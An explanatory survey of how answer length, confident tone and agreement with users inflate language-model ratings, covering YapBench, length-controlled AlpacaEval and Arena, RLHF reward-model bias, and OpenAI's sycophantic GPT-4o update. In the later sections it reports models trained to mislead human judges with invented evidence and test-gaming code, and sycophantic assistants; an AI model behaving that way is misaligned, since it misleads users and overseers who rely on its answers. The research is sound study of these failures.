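Models also differ in which kinds of replies they add text to. GPT-5 added about 9 characters to a typical factual answer but 273 to a typical reply to an unclear message. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash covered the atomic number of molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and a Spider-Man film, among other things.

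YapBench measures how much text models add to the shortest answer, not how much users would cut. The researchers agreed on the shortest answers among themselves and didn't ask users what they preferred. With "Venus" as the shortest answer, the explained answer has an excess of 151 characters and the flawed one 153, although the first adds something true and the second something false. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low rainfall and snowfall, not heat. Many people expect the answer to be the Sahara and would want that explanation, but YapBench counts it as excess.

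The test can't detect terse answers, because any response shorter than the researchers' own gets a perfect score of 0. The main results also include no check that answers are correct. The researchers left out the system prompt, and a company's own app may well produce shorter answers if its system prompt asks for them.

### Wordy answers are more often wrong

Sometimes a model writes more because it doesn't know the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. They told the models to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if they could, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

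Language models sometimes give verbose responses, which researchers call verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who hesitate and talk around a question when they are unsure. Asked what costumes some teenagers were forced to wear, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, another answered "It is very large". GPT-4o gave verbose responses 29% of the time, averaged over five sets of questions, and 50% of the time on questions about books and film scripts. Llama 3 70B did so least often, at 14%.

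The verbose responses were less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the correct answer's words appeared in each response. On questions about research papers, the average was 63% for concise responses and 42% for verbose ones. Across all five sets, every model scored lower when it was verbose, by an average of 12 percentage points. This measure favours long responses, which have more chances to include the right words, so the real gap may be larger.

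The researchers measured uncertainty in four models, and in all four it rose with the length of the response. They suggest that the cause lies in the first few tokens. When a model has learned the answer, an informative token such as "16.5" has a much higher probability than the rest. When it hasn't, the probabilities are more even, and the model often starts with something safe, such as repeating the question. It then takes more words to finish the sentence.

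Hard questions probably cause both the wordiness and the mistakes, so the link between them doesn't show that wordiness causes mistakes. If a model has no information about a dataset's size, its answer will be wrong at any length. The proposed remedy fits this explanation because it uses length as a warning sign. When a weaker model gives a verbose answer, a stronger model answers instead. With Mistral 7B as the weaker model and GPT-4o as the stronger one, only 16% of the final answers were verbose, compared with 29% for GPT-4o alone. The findings come from 2024 models and very short answers, so they don't show that a three-paragraph explanation is suspect when the user has asked for one.

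*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that when models write out their reasoning on maths problems, incorrect responses are generally much longer than correct ones. Training a model to prefer shorter responses cut average length by 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without dropping much. Most of the reduction came from the incorrect responses, so a good deal of their text had served no purpose.

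Extra text can also introduce mistakes. If each statement independently has a 98% chance of being true, an answer with ten statements contains a mistake about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for an answer with one. In an example from YapBench, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, has a larger diameter.

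*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a small test of this effect on 50 concise and 50 verbose answers, all based on supplied documents. A language model scored how well the documents supported each answer. Concise answers averaged 0.82, and verbose ones, which were about six times as long, averaged 0.64. Adjusting for length reversed the order, to 0.71 for concise answers and 0.82 for verbose ones, because a short answer makes fewer claims that could be unsupported. The adjusted scores are a fairer measure of how carefully the model uses its documents, but the unadjusted scores matter more to users, who read the whole answer, including the unsupported parts.

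### What longer answers do to readers

People have tended to rate longer responses higher. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, which uses a scale from 1 to 100. They measured 12 features of each response and controlled for which model wrote it. Length had the strongest association with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative.

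Participants' written comments fit this. Software found that 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers and 7% asked for shorter ones. It probably caught only about a fifth of such requests, so both figures are too low. Participants' tastes also differed in a fairly stable way. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings.

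However, PRISM dates from late 2023, and its median response was only 57 words. Preferring 80 words to 57 is different from preferring 400 to 200. As with BlenderBot, people preferred longer responses when the responses they were getting were short.

Longer responses also usually contain more information, so ratings like these can't separate a preference for length from a preference for content. A clean test would ask people to choose between the same information in 50 words and in 150. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came fairly close, although it measured confidence instead of preference. It kept the model's answer the same and varied the explanation. Some people saw only the answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about 9 words in all. Others saw a short or long explanation, with medians of 34 and 115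 words for GPT-3.5. In total, 179 people estimated how likely the answers were to be correct.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, as is often true of people who ask a chat model a question. An expert might make better use of a long explanation.

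*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect on people's decisions. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation, only 17% of participants' own answers were correct, a lower share than when it gave none. Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake.

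Learning is a different test, because a student has to understand the answer as well as believe it. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,718 moments when students on a university AI course told a chat tutor they were confused, or showed it by repeating a question. After a longer reply, the student's next message was less likely to show understanding and more likely to show renewed confusion. Understanding was more likely when the reply included a concrete example or comparison. The tutor may have written more when the problem was harder, so Sharmin and colleagues call for controlled studies before anyone designs a tutor around these results. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a confused student needs more text rather than a good example.

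### How much to write

Short answers save time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical excess on YapBench is 285 characters, or about 50 words, which take roughly 12 seconds to read. For someone who asks 40 questions a day, that adds up to about eight minutes. Short answers are also easier to check because they contain fewer claims.

A short answer also takes less computation to produce, because computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Borisov and colleagues estimate that generating a few dozen unnecessary tokens uses as much energy as an LED bulb does in a few seconds. That matters only because models write so many answers. The potential saving is large. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared models' responses with the target answers in several datasets. Responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 were mostly 3 to 10 times as long as the target, and those from Llama 3.1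 were often more than 10 times as long.

The best argument for a longer answer is that people don't always know what to ask. Someone who wants to undo a commit may not know that one of the commands deletes their work. Starting short makes sense in a conversation because users can ask for more, but they can only ask about things they know are missing. A warning therefore has to be in the first answer, while background and extra examples can usually wait for a follow-up question.

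Reasons fall somewhere in between. They are most useful to readers who can check them, such as a programmer who can run the code, or who have to adapt the advice to their own situation. If the credit card in the table charges no interest for a year, its owner can tell from the concise answer, but not from the terse one, that the advice doesn't apply. The experiments on confidence suggest that a longer explanation mostly makes the answer more convincing to readers who can't judge the reasons.

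A short answer is usually better for settled facts, routine commands and messages the model can't interpret. A longer one is better when the user is making a decision, wants to learn how something works, or could lose something by acting on an incomplete answer.

Developers have published similar instructions. The system prompt for Claude that Jurafsky and Martin quote ties length to the complexity of the question, and Nvidia's annotators judge length against what the user requested. Both rules work well for the planet question and for most advice. They work less well for the Git command, because the user most needs a warning but asked a simple question and didn't request one.

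## Separating length from quality

Raters who prefer the longer of two answers may like its content or may only be impressed that it looks thorough. This is confounding, in which two possible causes vary together, so a simple comparison can't separate their effects.

Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between models A and B:

| Lengths | Comparisons | A's wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
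| A's answer is twice as long | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| The answers are equally long | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| B's answer is twice as long | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Model A wins 60% of all its comparisons with model B, a lead of 70 Elo points. The lead disappears when their answers are equally long and reverses when B's answer is longer, so A is ahead only because it more often writes the longer answer.

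The table doesn't show whether A's lead reflects better answers. A's extra text may give reasons that B leaves out, or it may just restate the question. Looking only at the equal-length comparisons discards 70% of the votes, and the rest may come mostly from easy prompts that both models answer in a line. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect of length from all the votes.

### The length of OpenAI's summaries

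Stiennon and colleagues used only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to keep length from distorting their results. Within that range, their models still learned to write longer summaries than the human-written ones, because the labelers preferred longer summaries.

Their reward model favoured length more than people did. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the new version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. (An appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the improvement made the summary longer, the model preferred it 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%. In another test, the reward model scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about 42% of cases, although the repetition adds no detail that could explain the higher score.

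To estimate how much length had helped their models, the researchers added it to the Bradley–Terry formula. In that formula, the odds that A beats B are the ratio of their strengths, s_A / s_B. Now suppose that the ratio of the answers' lengths, L_A / L_B, also multiplies the odds, raised to some power c:

odds that A beats B = (s_A / s_B) × (L_A / L_B)^c

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. With r for the logarithm of a model's strength and σ for the logistic function, this gives:

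P(A beats B) = σ( r_A − r_B + c × log(L_A / L_B) )

This is a logistic regression with two inputs, the identity of the models and the log of the length ratio. Swapping A and B changes the sign of every term, so the two models' chances of winning still add up to 100%. Doubling the length has the same effect for a 20-token answer as for a 200-token one. Maximum likelihood estimates the strengths and c together.

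In the made-up example, the best fit is r_A = r_B and c = 1.22. Doubling an answer's length multiplies its odds of winning by 2^1.22, or 2.33, which raises a 50% win rate to 70%. To calculate a length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the log ratio of the lengths to zero, as if both answers were equally long. Only r_A − r_B remains, which is zero here, so A's win rate is 50%.

The method works only if the relative length of the two models' answers varies. If A's answers were always twice as long as B's and won 70% of the time, the votes would fit two explanations equally well: A was better and length had no effect, or the models were equally good and voters strongly preferred longer answers. Comparisons with other models can help distinguish these explanations, but only if length affects votes in the same way in those comparisons.

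On the Reddit posts, controlling for length lowered the win rate of OpenAI's models against the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. People would still have preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation. Training on people's choices therefore improved the summaries in ways other than length, at least within this narrow range of lengths.

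Length mattered more for news articles. On a scale from 1 to 7, labelers gave an article's first three sentences an average of 6.23 and the reference summary 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the reference, and a similar regression predicted that they would score only 5.68 at the same length. Adjusting for length removed most of their lead, but part of what it removed probably reflected better quality, since longer summaries also scored higher for covering the important points.

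### Adjusting the rankings

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. In the original version, developers could raise a model's score just by asking it to write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. Claude 2.1 scored higher when asked for detail than GPT-4 Turbo did when asked to be concise.

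The length-controlled version extends the summary regression:

P(model beats baseline) = σ( model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term )

Here d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. The function tanh levels off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three as only 0.995. The coefficient φ is estimated separately for each model. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. Setting d to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the controlled win rate.

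This reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also moved many models up or down the ranking:

| Model | Length compared with the baseline's | Original win rate | Controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, best of 16 responses | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

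The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that AlpacaEval had rewarded length more than Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that the new ranking is free of length bias, because those voters may have favoured long answers too.

The adjustment created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad responses to a few characters, and the regression would attribute those losses to length and predict that the model would have won with full-length responses. Doing this to GPT-4's responses raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length. This lowered the inflated score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the original.

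Arena introduced a similar adjustment in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, describes four extra inputs: the difference in length and the differences in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers:

length input = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. After putting all four inputs on a common scale, LMSYS found regression coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. With everything else equal, being one unit longer on this scale than the opposing answer raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS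 left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of voters' apparent preference for lists therefore came from lists appearing in longer answers.

The leader kept its place, but several other models moved a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
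| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended Arena's controls beyond length and formatting to include the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

A different group of voters also favoured longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

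Scale AI also found that users preferred responses that took longer to load. It attributes this to people associating a wait with more careful thought. Slower models may also have given better answers in ways the regression didn't measure. The length coefficient has the same problem, because it includes the effect of anything that tends to come with long answers and isn't a separate variable in the regression.

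### How much of the gain from RLHF was length?

A chat model trained with a reward model that favours length can learn to write longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in small Llama models trained on three public preference datasets. They grouped responses from before and after reinforcement learning into 20-token ranges of length. They then divided the average increase in reward within these groups by the total increase, which gives the share of the increase that did not come from longer responses.

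For WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to general questions, this share was 2%. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens during training, which left few responses from before and after training close enough in length to compare. A stronger KL penalty kept the average at 120 tokens, but the share was still only 15%.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

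reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest at the target length and falls on either side of it. The table shows win rates against the model before reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Share of reward gain not due to length | Ordinary reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack, technical questions | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
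| RLCD, conversations | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of choices. The judges were language models, which may favour length, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, training on the length-only reward produced shorter responses than picking the longest of eight (an average of 118 tokens against 141) but a higher win rate (56% against 48%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to describe more. Some of the gain from length may therefore have come from added content.

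The results show that these reward models had learned little that was more useful than length, but not that the same is true of RLHF in general. The chat models had only 7 billion parameters, and the WebGPT reward model predicted people's choices just 61.5% of the time. OpenAI's summaries, which people judged, kept most of their advantage after the adjustment for length.

The preference data favoured length only slightly. Always choosing the longer response would have matched the recorded choice 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. In most of the examples that the reward models learned with confidence, the recorded choice was the longer response. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer response higher.

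### Remedies in training

The simplest remedy is a length penalty. Singhal and colleagues tried adding this to the reward:

(1 − length / maximum length) × typical spread of the rewards

A response at half the maximum length gains half the spread in reward, and one over the maximum loses reward. Another remedy is to balance the preference data by length. For example, if the preferred response is 20 tokens longer in 100 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 60, the researchers randomly drop 40 of the 100 pairs. They also tried adding pairs that rank a prompt's rejected response above a preferred response to a different prompt. These pairs reward relevance and don't target length directly.

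The table shows the average length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary RLHF. A dash means training failed or has no reported result.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Balanced data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Added mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

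No remedy worked everywhere. The best result was on Stack, where balancing produced responses shorter than the original model's (203 tokens), and the judges still preferred them to responses from ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model 53% accurate, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. The mismatched pairs reduced the correlation on all three datasets without making the reward models less accurate.

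Developers can also try to separate length from reward inside the reward model. Dubois and colleagues describe earlier work that trained reward models to predict both a response's length and its reward while keeping the two apart. Other researchers have adapted this idea to training without a separate reward model.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer reward models still favored padding. They took 100 questions from Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them wordier, then rewrite the wordy versions back into shorter ones, so that both answers in a pair had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, scored the wordier answer higher about 60% of the time, and their choices often differed from those of the human majority.

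The rewriting did not isolate length perfectly. In the researchers' example, the short answer names three benefits of exercise. The long one is full of phrases such as "cardiovascular system functionality", but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day of jogging or cycling, which is advice a reader could reasonably want.

One study tried to reduce length bias by adding training pairs that ranked the preferred response above a deliberately padded version of the rejected one. The reward models' disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. The models' scores on a general test hardly changed, so the extra pairs did little harm.

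In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models for length bias using school maths problems, where a correct answer is easy to lengthen without introducing errors. Each problem had three answers: a concise correct one (171 words on average), a verbose correct one (477) and an incorrect one (184). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

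All five reward models failed this test, but their length biases differed. An older one, based on the DeBERTa model, was no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually picked it when it was verbose. Several newer ones were less accurate when the correct answer was verbose, sometimes scoring a wrong answer above it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses and had apparently overcorrected.

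Three of the five reward models came from Skywork's second generation, while those that scored wordy answers higher in 2025 were trained on earlier Skywork data. The tests were too different to show that the bias reversed from one generation to the next. A 477-word solution to a school maths problem is also irritating, whereas a longer answer about exercise may not be. Still, a developer who assumes every reward model rewards length, and adds a penalty to correct for it, could make some of them worse.

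Fein and colleagues tried a remedy that works in either direction and needs no retraining. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for the verbose correct answers and for the concise ones, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which verbose answers differ from concise ones. They then removed that direction from every response:

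new h = h − (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far h points in that direction. This narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers without reducing accuracy on the concise ones.

### Credit for useful detail

The main objection to all these adjustments is that they also remove credit for useful detail. Suppose one model warns users that a Git command will delete their work, and another doesn't. The first model's answers will be longer, and raters may prefer them because of the warning. The regression has no input for warnings, so it attributes some of this preference to length, and setting the length difference to zero removes that part from the model's score.

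LMSYS acknowledges that adjusting for length can also remove credit for quality, and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena gives a similar caution about its adjustment for sentiment. Some evidence suggests that the lost credit is substantial. Borisov and colleagues cite an analysis of model judges by Hu and colleagues, which concludes that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information.

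One reply is that the adjustment removes credit for the amount of text but not for using it well. A model that fits a warning into 50 words will still beat one that spends 50 words on pleasantries. This is probably why people would still have preferred OpenAI's summaries at equal length. But the reply is less convincing when a good answer needs more space than a bad one.

Defenders can also point out that length is easy to change. Adding one sentence to the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by more than 40 percentage points, and a ranking of models shouldn't depend so heavily on such an instruction. However, the instruction changes more than length. Setting a minimum reply length for BlenderBot also affected the topics of its replies, and *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) examines the same problem in current models, where asking for one stylistic trait can alter others.

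It may be better to compare answers of the same length than to predict how they would compare if their lengths were equal. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval that matches each response with a reference of similar length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) puts the desired length in the prompt, on the grounds that many requests don't make clear how long the answer should be. It also found that one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval could still vary between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. With a stated limit, a model can earn full credit for any detail that fits, but the limit has to be sensible, and users rarely give one.

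LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomized trials of response length. If the content stayed the same, the trials would measure how much people like length for its own sake, but not how much detail people need.

For now, the safest course is to publish rankings both with and without an adjustment for length, as Arena does for text, vision, search and documents. In Scale AI's ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first before the adjustment and fourth after it. People who will use a model with its default settings can go by the unadjusted ranking, but a developer who plans to set the length of answers in a system prompt will learn more from the adjusted one.

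## When the preferred answer is not the better one

Length is not the only thing that wins an answer more votes than its content deserves. A confident tone does too, and so does agreeing with the user. Developers who rank or train models by preference rely on an argument that they rarely spell out:

1. Raters can tell which of two answers is better.
2. They choose the answer they judge to be better.
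3. Their judgement matches what is good for the user in the long run.
4. Averaging over many raters removes whatever mistakes remain.

If all four claims were always true, developers could treat a win rate as a measure of quality. Each is true only some of the time, and researchers have measured how each one fails.

### Confident errors and admissions of ignorance

The chat models of 2015 answered "I don't know" to almost everything. By 2022, Anthropic's reward model had the opposite fault. Bai and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses in which researchers had already decided which was more helpful, honest or harmless. It scored the right response higher in 86% of pairs, while people averaged 75% on the same test. But in three pairs it scored the wrong response much higher. Each time, the better response was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a thorough, sophisticated-sounding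 answer with misleading information in it.

In the worst case, the reward model scored a response with false information much higher than one that apologized for not knowing and suggested Google. The user had asked how the US presidential election works. The higher-scoring response claimed to have looked this up on a government website and explained the Electoral College in some detail, but it said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 to win. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270.

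Anthropic's researchers wrote that bad answer themselves. The reward model had been trained only on text by language models, so it may have been unusually likely to misjudge an answer written by people. It's also debatable how much better the honest answer is, since "Google it" doesn't help the user and the wrong answer does explain what electors are. Still, a user who doesn't know the numbers can't tell which parts of the wrong answer to trust. The workers whose choices trained the reward model had often preferred responses with dead links, which is probably why it gave high scores to answers that look well researched.

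Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone on people directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under instructions hidden from the raters. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain tone and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table excludes refusals.

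| Tone | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the assertive responses were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 responses in each style, so the differences between their three percentages could be due to chance. But the crowdworkers reported less than a tenth as many errors in the assertive responses as the researchers did, a gap too large to be due to chance.

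### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

If raters miss errors in confident text, a model trained on their choices should learn to write wrong answers that raters accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 150 hours of human judgements on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

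Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students with experience in Python judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly. The researchers compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on judgements of this task. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

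| Task and reward | Wrong responses that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their responses. People misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

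The untrained model's errors were often easy to spot. It would defend one answer at the start and the other by the end, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible, such as a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator thought of but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's attempt at the same puzzle.

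Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious problem in this study's training code. It cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to under 500, which left 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The reward models saw none of the passage, so training could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With the Arena reward model, training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where the cuts were milder.

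The criticism is convincing, and it means the study can't show how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. But it doesn't explain away the judges' mistakes. They had the whole passage and a financial incentive to judge correctly, yet they still accepted many more wrong answers once the arguments improved. Three minutes is short for a text that takes about 15 minutes to read, but Wen and colleagues point out that the anonymous users who supply much of the feedback on chat models may spend only a minute.

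### Agreeing with the user

Raters who can tell which answer is better may still choose on other grounds. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, people scored responses by whatever criteria they liked, and refusals lowered the scores most. Factual errors lowered the scores much less, either because people missed the errors or because they minded them less than getting no answer.

People may also prefer a response because it agrees with them. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

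To see whether people's choices encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a formula much like the one for reward models:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much the feature affects which response people prefer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of people's choices, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

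Preference and quality conflict most clearly when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a curt correction of each. A language model then wrote a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the curt correction 95% of the time, partly because the curt correction gave no reasons and the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The agreeing answer usually lost to the explained correction, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

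Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes look more like failures to spot a convincing falsehood than a liking for flattery.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, distinguishes sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right, a distinction earlier work often skipped. The study used a language model to grade how far each response in three preference datasets agreed with the user's claim, and whether the claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

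| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The two responses were usually similar in how agreeable they were. In Arena's data, for instance, they were equally agreeable in 52% of comparisons. When they differed, people picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Arena's and Anthropic's data, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. This preference is weak, and the more agreeable response people picked was often the right answer.

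Invalid moral claims in the Arena data are the exception. These are cases where someone defends how they treated another person, say, and shouldn't get the backing they want. An Arena voter is usually the person who made the claim, which may be why agreement wins so often. The contrast with Community Alignment is encouraging, because it suggests that the way developers collect choices can reduce the problem. (Meta also built Community Alignment, so a check by somebody else would be welcome.)

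### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy came from ordinary users' clicks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. More seriously, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes, in what it calls an early assessment, that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes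 to how the model used its memory of the user may also have contributed. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, and were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update.

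By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that its updated ChatGPT model was not working as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's preferences develop over time.

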